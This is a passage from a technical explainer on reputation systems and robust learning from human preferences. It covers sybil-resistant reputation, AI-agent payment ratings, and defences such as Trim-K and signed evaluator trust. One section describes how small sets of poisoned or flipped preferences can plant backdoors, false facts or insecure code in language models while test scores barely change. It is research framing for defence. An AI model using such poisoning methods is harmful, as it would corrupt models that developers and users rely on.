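Before the break-even point, the guarantee allows honest users to end up worse off than if they had refused every interaction. At α = 0.5, guaranteeing 90% of the ideal payoff takes about 4.1 million rounds per user, a thousand times as many as breaking even.

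The later version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), describes the protocol as converging to optimal behaviour after a constant number of interactions per user. This number does not grow with the size of the community, but it can still be far larger than anyone will complete. These are worst-case figures, and Christiano notes that the protocol might do better in practice. He also thinks the bound can probably be improved to match the lower bound, which would give the figures in the last column.

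Information about who knows whom can reduce the number of rounds needed to break even. In his dissertation, Christiano assumes that the protocol has a map of users' social connections and that few of the honest users' connections lead to dishonest users. Suppose everyone has 1,000 connections and 1% of honest users' connections lead to dishonest users. If the result carries over to the favour game, the number of rounds needed falls by a factor of about 60, again ignoring constants, to about 70 per user at α = 0.5 and 1.1 million at α = 0.1.

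### What learning from experience cannot prevent

All these methods require the learner to act on some bad advice before it can identify who gave it. They limit the total damage over many rounds but can't prevent a single catastrophic mistake, so they work best when each mistake is small.

In the favour game, the parameter ρ has to cover the worst payoff possible in one interaction, and the break-even time is proportional to ρ³. If a user could lose 4,000 instead of 4 in one interaction, the break-even time at α = 0.5 would rise from about 4,100 rounds per user to about 4 trillion. Christiano suggests that a better protocol might treat extreme harm, such as a physical assault, as strong evidence of dishonesty, because it should never happen between honest users. Honest users might then suffer such harm at most about once per dishonest user, but somebody would still have to suffer it. A learner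 that cannot tolerate this has to check cases before acting on them.

The methods also assume that honest users report their own experiences truthfully. A rater in the Influence Limiter gains the most influence by telling the truth, but a user in the favour game can gain by understating their benefits, because they then give less in return. Christiano shows that no protocol can offer his guarantee in general and also make honesty the best strategy for everyone. His protocol therefore relies on some users being honest even when lying would benefit them.

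The learner also has to receive the outcome of one decision before it makes the next. If the protocol approves 1,000 interactions at once, a dishonest user can cheat in all of them before anyone's trust in that user falls. Christiano notes that the shortfall can then grow in proportion to the number of simultaneous interactions.

Finally, users have to keep the same identity from one round to the next. If a cheater can return under a new name, the record of their past behaviour is useless. The favour protocol limits the damage per dishonest identity, so an attacker can do more total damage by creating extra identities, known as sybils. If sybils reduce the honest share from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even time becomes 64 times as long.

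### Making fake identities expensive

One remedy is to charge for new identities. Christiano suggests that a new user could pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction went well. An attacker could then recover the money only by being useful. He had not proved this would work, and his dissertation three years later still lists entry fees as an open problem.

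Another remedy is to have existing users vouch for new ones. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. Users with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as World Health Organization addresses, start with a trust score of 1 and can vouch for others. The trust a user passes on is split among the people they vouch for and shrinks by at least 20% at each step. One fully trusted user can therefore add at most 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, or 4 units of trust in total, however many fake accounts they vouch for. Tournesol also gives untrusted users a small vote but limits their combined influence on each video.

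Both remedies require new rules for joining. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to get similar protection from payments that buyers have already made. They study a market in which AI agents buy online services from each other without human approval. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Anyone can list a service or open any number of accounts. Reputation systems for such agents can be very cheap to manipulate. The paper cites an estimate that shifting the median score in an existing system cost $0.0027.

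Anduin rates sellers separately for each buyer, including only sellers that the buyer has not used. It finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers as this buyer and traces where else they spent money. Each chain of payments from the buyer to a new seller adds the amount of its smallest payment to that seller's rating. If the buyer paid one seller $4, and another customer paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, the chain adds $4 to the new seller's rating.

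An attacker who wants to raise its own service's rating can have fake buyers pay for it at almost no cost, because the money returns to the attacker. But these payments count only if the fake buyers have also paid sellers that the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at those sellers can get a rating of at most m, however many fake buyers it creates.

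They then calculated the cost of manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331 over 90 days. The table compares a simpler rule, which counts how many similar buyers have used a seller, with the version of Anduin that makes first place most expensive to capture.

| Attacker's goal | Counting similar buyers | Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
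| Top five for all 813 buyers | $138 | $1,661 |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

The protection reduces accuracy only slightly. Anduin gave first place to the new seller that a buyer chose next in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the simpler rule. But an attacker may still find manipulation worthwhile. The largest buyer spent $12,612 in 90 days, so an attacker who paid $291 to reach first place would recover the money by capturing 2.3% of that spending.

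Anduin also treats payment as a sign of satisfaction instead of checking outcomes directly, so a buyer who paid once and got nothing useful still raises the seller's rating. About half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them. New buyers have no payment history from which to calculate ratings, and when several AI agents share one account, Anduin mixes up their preferences.

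The bound holds only if the attacker controls no seller that the buyer already uses and no honest buyer has paid the service that the attacker is promoting. An attacker could violate the first condition by selling the buyer something cheap and useful. Its fake buyers could then pay that seller as much as they liked, and the money would go back to the attacker.

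## Poisoned preference data for language models

A developer who trains a language model on people's preferences usually has no outcome to check them against, whereas a buyer soon finds out whether a paid service worked. The developer therefore has to rely on honest comparisons outnumbering false ones. Honest comparisons are almost always the majority in the dataset as a whole, but they may not be on a single subject.

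Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 500 of them are false. The honest share α is 99.5%, far above the majority barrier. But if all 500 concern one medicine, and only 300 honest comparisons mention it, the attacker has a *local majority*, with 62.5% of the comparisons on that subject. If every honest evaluator prefers the accurate answer and every false comparison favours an inaccurate one, a reward model that fits this subject separately will score the inaccurate answer higher by log(500/300), or 0.51. The other 99,200 comparisons, on subjects such as cooking and code, contain little information about the medicine.

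The developer may not notice. If questions about the medicine make up 0.3% of a test, getting all of them wrong lowers the total score by at most 0.3 percentage points.

### How much poison a rare subject can absorb

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), proved a limit that explains this example. They consider a learner that has to classify new cases with an error rate below ε, whatever mixture of cases the honest examples come from. It can succeed only if the malicious share satisfies

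1 − α < ε/(1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, the malicious share must stay below 9.1%. No amount of data or computing time raises this limit.

The proof is an indistinguishability argument. Suppose a learner trains a spam filter on 1,000 honest examples, and two candidate rules agree on all but 100 of them, which are all messages of one rare kind. An attacker adds 100 examples of that kind with the opposite label. Each rule now has 100 examples supporting it, and the data would be identical if the other rule were correct and the attacker had supplied the other 100. If the learner picks the wrong rule, it will misclassify every message of the rare kind, which is 10% of honest cases. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

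In general, the attacker has to match the number of honest examples of the rare kind, so 1 − α = αε, which gives the formula above. An attacker with a larger share can leave the data just as ambiguous by submitting honest examples part of the time. Kearns and Li's version draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, but the calculation is the same. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the theorem for a single stream of examples. Solving the formula for ε gives the minimum error under malicious noise mentioned earlier.

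Of all the honest comparisons, 0.3% are about the medicine, so 300 false comparisons about it would have been enough to make the right answer impossible to identify. A developer who wants a guarantee on subjects this rare has to keep false comparisons below 0.3% of the whole dataset.

A learner can get close to this limit. Kearns and Li show that with finitely many candidate rules, a learner can reach an error rate of ε by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, as long as the malicious share is below ε/4. For an error rate of 10%, that means below 2.5%. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing time.

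### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO keeps a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference, and treats the change in a response's probability as its reward:

reward = β · log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference).

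The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. DPO fits these rewards to the evaluators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward-model training does.

Suppose β = 1, and training has doubled the probability of the response an evaluator chose and halved the probability of the one the evaluator rejected. Their rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, a difference of 1.39, so the formula gives the evaluator's choice a probability of 80%. If an attacker had reversed the comparison, training would have lowered the probability of the response the evaluator chose and raised the probability of the other.

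### Experiments with poisoned preferences

In an early demonstration in 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to plant a backdoor in a language model, so that a secret trigger in the prompt made it comply with harmful requests.

Later experiments found that reversing a small share of preferences can have large effects. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text and learn through DPO. Reversing 2% of the preferences made the attack succeed 84% of the time on one task and 98.5% on another. On a third task, reversing 5% made it succeed 64% of the time. The paper's own attack did better on the third task. It altered only the images and left every preference correct, so a developer who checked the preferences would have found nothing wrong.

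An attacker may need fewer false labels than such experiments use. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flipped labels needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Its method can take a poisoned dataset and find another that produces the same reward model with fewer flipped labels.

Much earlier work assumed the attacker could write both the prompts and the responses in the training data. But companies also train models on votes from ordinary users, who can only choose their prompts and rate what the model produces. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such user could plant false information. The simulated attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, and upvoted the statement when it appeared.

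The main experiments trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single upvotes and downvotes. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so up to 65% of the time. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. When the attack targeted code, the model wrote programs with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks. Its scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

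Hillel and colleagues then varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. The result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They suggest that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them. The attacker supplied only 1% of the data but probably nearly all of the data about those headlines, and such a local majority would produce this result.

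The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the headlines. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The figures under DPO were far lower than those under KTO, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that their open models lacked. The experiments show that ordinary users' votes can change what a model treats as fact, but they are weaker evidence that a few hundred votes could do this to a large commercial model.

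*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who adds false comparisons needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. This seems to contradict the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. A likely explanation is that the attacker in that analysis wants to move the model's whole behaviour to a chosen target. An attacker who wants to change its behaviour on one subject only has to outweigh the honest data on that subject.

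### What robust methods guarantee

Some methods come with a proven limit on the damage that corrupted data can do. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gave the first proof of such a limit for offline learning from preferences, in which the dataset is complete before training starts. The method estimates a range of reward models that could be correct despite the corruption, and chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward across that range.

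How fast the error grows with corruption depends on how well the data cover the possible responses. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. If the data cover every direction in which responses can differ, the error is roughly proportional to the corrupted share, 1 − α. If the data cover only the best solution and a limited set of alternatives, the known bounds are proportional to √(1 − α). At a corrupted share of 1%, the square root is 10%, so the bound can be ten times larger with weaker coverage. They prove bounds of both kinds for several agents with separate preferences.

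Rare subjects remain a problem even with full coverage. Nika and colleagues' bound for that case contains a term proportional to (1 − α)/ξ, where ξ measures how much data there is in the least-covered direction. If the medicine has a direction of its own and accounts for 0.3% of the honest comparisons, ξ is about 0.003. With 0.5% of the data corrupted, the ratio is about 1.7, ignoring constants, which is too large to give any guarantee when rewards range from 0 to 1.

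In online learning, the learner collects comparisons as it acts, and the guarantees limit its regret. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison per round. An adversary sees each honest label and can flip up to C of them over T rounds. If the learner wants a high average reward, the leading terms of its regret are

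(d/κ)(√T + C),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features that describe an outcome, and κ is the smallest slope of the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. The √T term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the flipped labels add an amount proportional to their number.

The method limits the effect of flipped labels by giving less weight to comparisons in directions the learner has explored little, where one false label can do the most harm. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary cannot change the weight by flipping that label.

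For a fixed number of flips, the regret per round shrinks towards zero. But if the adversary flips a fixed share of the labels, C grows with T, and the bound on regret per round never falls below about d(1 − α)/κ. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, κ is at most 1/4, so with ten features and 5% of labels flipped, the bound is at least 2 per round. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, even a learner that always makes the worst choice loses at most 2 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 384 features, the same is true when about 0.13% of labels are flipped.

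Avoiding rare disasters is even harder. Ni and Lai also consider a learner that tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes. If that average covers only the worst tenth, the √T term grows by a factor of about 3.2 and the term for flipped labels by a factor of ten. The flipped labels matter more here because a few false labels about bad outcomes can change which behaviour looks safe.

A developer might hope to reduce the damage by collecting labels from more sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that M sources each judge every comparison. Each source may depart from an ideal evaluator, provided that the differences between their choice probabilities add up to at most ω over T rounds. The method's regret is about

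√(T/M) + ω.

A source whose probabilities are off by half a percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds has ω = 50. With 100 such sources, the first term is 10 and the total is 60. Adding sources can reduce the 10 but not the 50, because all of them might be wrong in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the ω term. They also show that pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can raise the regret to about ω√T, which is 5,000 in this example.

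### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues found that in a *log-linear* model, a developer can tell in advance how much damage a false comparison would do, which makes robust training easier. In such a model, a fixed list of features describes each response, and training changes only the features' weights. Let v be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. Flipping the label changes that comparison's contribution to the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the current weights are.

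Suppose the model gives the evaluator's choice a probability of 80%. The comparison contributes −0.2βv to the gradient with its original label and +0.8βv with the label flipped. At 60%, the contributions are −0.4βv and +0.6βv, so flipping the label changes the contribution by βv in both cases.

This also limits how much an attacker can do with a given number of flips. Each feature list has a length of at most 1, so v has a length of at most 2, and one flip shifts the summed gradient by at most 2β. If β = 1 and the attacker's target requires a shift of length 1,000, the attacker must flip at least 500 labels.

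In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026), the same team uses this property in a defence called *Trim-K Robust-DPO*, where K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. The defence has three steps.

1. Give each comparison a score of β‖v‖, the size of the change that flipping it would cause.
2. Remove the K comparisons with the highest scores.
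3. Train with ordinary DPO on the rest.

Flipping a label reverses v without changing its length, so an attacker cannot change the scores by flipping labels. The method removes the comparisons that would do the most harm if their labels were false, without trying to identify which labels are false.

Removing comparisons also biases the result, even when every label is honest. With N comparisons in total, the K removed ones account for at most 2βK/N of the average gradient. The remaining ones now carry more weight, which can shift the average by another 2βK/N. The bias is therefore at most

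4βK/N.

Any flipped labels that remain can add up to Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the highest remaining score.

These limits alone do not show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most 2βK/N, half the limit on the bias from trimming. If β = 1 and K is 30% of the data, the limit is 0.6 without a defence and 1.2 with trimming. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not rank methods. Trimming helps only if it removes many false labels and the remaining honest comparisons support much the same behaviour as the full set.

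### When trimming works

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, after flipping 30% of the labels. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models are identical, to measure how far each trained model's response probabilities were from those of a model trained on the honest labels.

The table includes versions that penalize moving away from the reference model, and two older methods. One corrects for labels that flip at random, and the other, WDPO, is meant to handle changes in whose preferences the data represent.

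| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring comparisons | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data, and trimming the same number of comparisons from honest data gave the same distance. Trimming barely helps against random flips, because about 30% of the remaining labels are still false.

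Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped comparisons had scores high enough for removal, so trimming reduced the false share only from 30% to about 25%, while discarding nearly 28,000 honest comparisons. Adding the penalty helped much more, and trimming then reduced the distance by another 9%. The correction for random flips worked best against random errors but worst against this attack, so a developer who mistakes an attack for carelessness and applies it can make the damage worse.

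The defence can also do more harm than the attack. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalty moved plain DPO more than flipping 5% of the labels did. With 20% or 30% flipped, Trim-K with the penalty did better than plain DPO, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. On the Stanford data with 30% flipped, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.110 to 0.043, and trimming reduced it further to 0.039. These distances come from a simpler comparison between two responses, so they aren't on the same scale as those in the table.

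The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards more honest data than necessary. Yang and colleagues tested several values on datasets with 20% of the labels flipped and picked the best by comparison with a model trained on honest labels, which a real developer would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was to remove nothing.

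High-scoring comparisons are the ones in which the two responses differ most, so discarding them often removes the most informative data about what evaluators want. Yang and colleagues also propose a softer version that keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. When they applied both versions to honest data with K set to 30%, the softer one moved the model by 0.007, compared with 0.018 for discarding. The softer version was less effective against flips of the highest-scoring comparisons, with a distance of 0.064.

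All of these guarantees are for log-linear models. The main experiments trained only weights on 384 fixed features from a small text model, not a whole language model. If a neural network's features also change during training, the effect of a flip changes too, so scores computed beforehand can become wrong.

Trim-K also cannot detect a local majority, because honest and false comparisons about the same responses get the same score. Suppose all 800 comparisons about the medicine involve the same two answers. Unless the cutoff falls among them, the method either keeps all 800, of which the attacker supplied 62.5%, or removes them all and leaves the model with no feedback about the medicine.

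## Learning a reward from evaluators who may be reversed

Trim-K ignores who made each comparison, even though developers often have this information and it can be valuable. An evaluator who nearly always picks the worse of two responses provides good evidence about which is better, as long as the learner knows to reverse that evaluator's votes. Finding out which evaluators are reversed is the hard part.

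### How honest mistakes lower the limit

Suppose each honest evaluator picks the better of two responses with probability p, and each adversary always picks the worse one. The better response then gets a share αp of the pooled votes. It wins only if αp is more than one half, so the adversarial share has to satisfy

1 − α < 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest evaluators never err, the limit on the share of adversaries is one half. If honest evaluators are right 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts when the better response's reward is higher by 1, the limit is 31.5%. With 32 adversaries among 100 evaluators, the 68 honest ones cast an average of 49.6 votes for the better response, which is less than a majority.

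Close comparisons are easier to reverse. When one option's reward leads by 0.1, honest evaluators are right only 52.5% of the time, and the limit falls to 4.8%. For a lead of 2, the limit is 43%.

The adversarial ranking model described earlier had a limit of one half for every value of p, because its adversaries also misjudge which response is better and sometimes vote for it by accident. An adversary can do the full damage only if it knows which response is better.

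### A trust value that can be negative

These limits apply to a learner that counts all votes equally. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method called TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), which learns a reward model and a trust value for each evaluator at the same time. They use it to train simulated robots from comparisons between recordings of the robots' behaviour. If evaluator k has trust tₖ, the model assumes that

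P(evaluator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−tₖ(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward multiplied by trust. If A's reward is higher by 1, an evaluator with a trust of 1 picks A 73% of the time, one with a trust of 0 picks it 50% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 picks it 27% of the time.

Training adjusts the trust values by gradient descent. Let Δ be the current lead r(A) − r(B), and let y be 1 if the evaluator picked A and 0 if the evaluator picked B. The slope of the training penalty with respect to tₖ is

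(σ(tₖΔ) − y) · Δ,

where σ is the logistic function. Gradient descent moves tₖ in the opposite direction to the slope. Suppose A leads by 2 and the evaluator's trust is 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance of a vote for A. If the evaluator picks A, the slope is −1 and trust rises. If the evaluator picks B, the slope is +1 and trust falls. An evaluator who keeps disagreeing with the reward model ends up with negative trust. For one who votes at random, the pushes cancel out on average when trust is 0, and at any other value the average push is back towards 0.

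Once an evaluator's trust is negative, their votes help to train the reward model. For any rewards, the formula gives a vote for B from someone with a trust of −1 the same probability as a vote for A from someone with a trust of 1, so the two votes have the same effect on the rewards. An evaluator who is wrong 73% of the time is as informative as one who is right 73% of the time.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to single comparisons in DPO, giving each one a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the comparison uninformative, and a weight below 0.5 reverses its label.

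### Why the votes cannot show which side is reversed

In TTP, the probability of every vote depends only on the product tₖ(r(A) − r(B)). Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves this product unchanged:

(−tₖ) · (−r(A) + r(B)) = tₖ(r(A) − r(B)).

Any given set of votes is therefore equally likely under both versions, so no amount of voting data can favour one over the other. Here is an example with three evaluators.

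| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 2 | −2 |
| Reward of B | 0 | 0 |
| Trust in Ann and Ben | 1 | −1 |
| Trust in Carl | −1 | 1 |
| Chance that Ann picks A | 88% | 88% |
| Chance that Carl picks A | 12% | 12% |

A robot trained on version 1 learns to do A, and one trained on version 2 learns to do B. The same ambiguity arose earlier with accuracies, because reversing every annotator's skill left the agreement rates unchanged.

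Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity that matters if chains of comparisons connect all the recordings and chains of shared comparisons connect all the evaluators. If two versions of the rewards and trust values fit equally well, the product of trust and reward difference must match for every comparison. Each evaluator's reward differences in the second version are then a fixed multiple of those in the first. Two evaluators who judged the same pair must have the same multiple, provided the two rewards differ, so the chains of shared comparisons give every evaluator the same multiple. TTP always scales the largest trust value to a size of 1, which leaves only 1 and −1 as possible multiples. The rewards can also all shift by a constant, but this changes no comparison.

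Whether TTP learns the correct reward or its reverse depends on how training starts. Every reward starts at zero and every evaluator starts with the same positive trust, so the first training steps fit the pooled votes. The side with more influence on those votes sets the direction, and the trust values then reinforce it. If the reversed side has more influence, the honest evaluators end up with negative trust. The threshold for pooled votes should therefore apply to TTP as well. If honest evaluators are right 73% of the time and adversaries always pick the worse option, TTP is likely to learn the reversed reward once adversaries exceed about 31.5% of evaluators.

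### Tests of signed trust

Hosseini and colleagues first tested TTP on simulated votes with known true rewards. Each of four evaluators judged 256 pairs that no other evaluator saw. Reversed evaluators chose each option with the probability that an honest evaluator would choose the other. The table shows how often, over 200 runs, the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Evaluators | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start at large random values |
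|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 1 voting at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 honest, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 honest, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With a large random initialization, the reward model ranks the recordings before it is trained on any votes. The first trust updates then favour whichever evaluators happen to agree with that arbitrary ranking.

The experiments also covered all 66 mixtures of honest, reversed and random evaluators in a pool of ten. Starting from zero, TTP found the right direction about 99% of the time when honest evaluators outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the two groups were equal, and it learned the reversed reward when the reversed group was larger. Random evaluators had little effect, so TTP could succeed even when honest evaluators were a minority of the whole pool. This does not contradict the majority barrier, because random evaluators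 do not imitate honest ones.

In the robot experiments, three evaluators were honest and one was reversed. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half of TTP's success rate. PEBBLE, which weights all evaluators equally, stayed near zero. Equal weighting can therefore fail in practice well before the theoretical limit. When the fourth evaluator voted at random instead, the gap between the methods was smaller.

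A reversed evaluator could be more useful than a random one. On a walking task with two honest and three random evaluators, the robot's average score after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one of the random evaluators with a reversed one raised it to 533. This kind of replacement helped in three of four tests, though the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that someone may disagree with the majority most of the time because of different values rather than error. TTP would then count that person's votes as evidence against what they want, which is worse than ignoring them.

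### The same model on real crowds

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to rank a fixed list of items. Its algorithm alternately estimates the items' rewards and each worker's competence, the paper's term for signed trust.

On real data, the gains over the plain Bradley–Terry model were small. In one dataset, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. Estimating competence raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 79.0% to 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions, so there may have been few bad workers left to find. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the share rose from 68.0% to 69.6%.

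The method helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data. As spammers rose to 44.4% of workers, the plain model's rankings became substantially worse, while methods that estimate signed competence held up best. The test did not include a hostile majority.

The algorithm starts every worker at a competence of 0.8, which in effect assumes that most workers are honest. Shejole and colleagues report that starting at −0.8 gives identical performance, and they attribute this to the symmetry between the two versions. But the symmetry only means that both versions fit the data equally well. Starting at −0.8 should reverse the whole ranking, so identical accuracy would require another step that chooses the direction.

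### Evaluators who are honest only some of the time

A learner can use checks against the truth to determine whether feedback is reversed, without assuming that most evaluators are honest. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) gives each evaluator a single weight and updates it as in the expert-advice method, using occasional checks instead of outcomes.

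In one test, an agent moves around a grid that contains a goal, lava and some worthless "candy". Four fifths of the evaluators give the candy a high score and score stepping into lava at −1, when the true value is −50. The checks cover only the lava, but they expose these evaluators, and the agent learns to head for the goal. Averaging the scores or taking their median fails. In a separate test, the Dawid–Skene model also fails once most evaluators are biased.

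The lava checks work here because the evaluators who lie about candy also lie about lava. An evaluator who was honest about lava and lied only about candy would pass every check and keep full weight.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026), also by Ghasemi and Crowley, studies evaluators of this kind, such as someone who judges arithmetic honestly but agrees with whatever a user believes about politics. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as the subject of a question, and chooses an action. Every evaluator then scores that action. Regret here is the true reward lost by not choosing the best action in each context.

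The impossibility theorem concerns disputed contexts, which come up in a share μ of rounds and in which the honest share α is below one half. Two situations can produce identical reports but have different best actions in those contexts. If the better action is worth Δ more than the other, any learner without audits has regret of at least ΔμT/4 over T rounds in one of the two situations.

### Repairing the proof

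The theorem is right, but the pair of situations in the printed proof does not establish it. Suppose there are ten evaluators, four of them honest, and two actions, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the printed proof, the adversaries always score action 1 at 0.3 and action 2 at 0.7. The average scores for action 1 are then as follows.

| Printed version | Evaluators 1–4 | Evaluators 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
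| Situation A: action 1 is better | 0.7 (honest) | 0.3 (adversarial) |
| Situation B: action 2 is better | 0.3 (honest) | 0.3 (adversarial) |

The learner can tell situations A and B apart because the evaluators disagree in A and all agree in B. The proof relies on the claim that swapping the honest and adversarial scores leaves the reports unchanged. But the adversaries' scores are fixed, so only the honest scores change between the situations.

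The proof would still fail if all six adversaries reported the opposite of the truth, because a learner that knew 40% of the evaluators were honest could believe the smaller group.

Arranging the adversaries as in the earlier restaurant example fixes the proof. A group of adversaries exactly as large as the honest group mirrors it, and the remaining adversaries report the same thing in both situations.

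| Repaired version | Evaluators 1–4 | Evaluators 5–8 | Evaluators 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A: action 1 is better | 0.7 (honest) | 0.3 (adversarial) | 0.5 (adversarial) |
| Situation B: action 2 is better | 0.7 (adversarial) | 0.3 (honest) | 0.5 (adversarial) |

Action 2 gets the same scores with 0.7 and 0.3 swapped. Each evaluator sends the same reports in both situations, so knowing who sent each report does not help tell the situations apart.

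The repaired pair also doubles the printed bound. Suppose the learner chooses action 1 with probability x in a disputed context. Its average loss is (1 − x)Δ in situation A and xΔ in situation B. These add up to Δ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more. The regret is therefore at least ΔμT/2 in one situation. With Δ = 0.4 and disputed contexts in 5% of 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 100.

All ten evaluators can be honest in every other context, so their overall records may look excellent even though most of them are adversarial in the context that matters.

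### Learning where to trust each evaluator

Ghasemi and Crowley avoid the impossibility by using audits, which show whether the chosen action was really good. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, represents each context with d features and repeats five steps.

1. Predict how far to trust each evaluator in the current context, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate the reward of each action, add a bonus for uncertainty and choose the action with the highest total.
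3. Collect the evaluators' scores for that action.
4. With probability q, audit the action. Raise or lower the predicted trust in each evaluator for similar contexts, depending on whether the evaluator's score matched the audit.
5. Update the reward estimates, weighting each score by the trust predicted in step 1.

Trust cannot be negative here, so the algorithm ignores reversed evaluators instead of flipping their scores.

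Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

√(Tv/q) + d√T + εT.

The first term is how much the algorithm loses by trusting the wrong evaluators while it learns where each one is reliable. Here v measures how complicated the boundary can be between contexts where an evaluator is honest and contexts where it is dishonest. For a straight boundary, v is d + 1. Auditing four times as often halves this term.

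The second term is the usual regret from learning the rewards. The third arises because the algorithm treats an evaluator whose bias is at most ε as reliable and never corrects that bias. With 20 features, 100,000 rounds, audits in 5% of rounds and ε = 0.01, the three terms are about 6,500, 6,300 and 1,000. If only 1% of rounds have audits, the first term rises to about 14,500.

Trusting a dishonest evaluator is a worse mistake than distrusting an honest one, because it can permanently bias the reward estimates and make regret keep growing in proportion to time. Distrusting an honest evaluator only wastes data, and if the algorithm throws away three quarters of the useful scores, the second term doubles.

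The proof assumes that in every context, an audit is right about an evaluator more than half the time. An evaluator who praises every action can violate this assumption. Once the learner chooses mostly good actions, constant praise usually matches the audits, which can lead the algorithm to trust an evaluator whose scores contain no information.

### The test with 80% adversarial evaluators

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the algorithm on simulated data with 20 features, five actions and ten evaluators. Two were honest. Three told the truth in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half. The other five gave every action a score of about 1.

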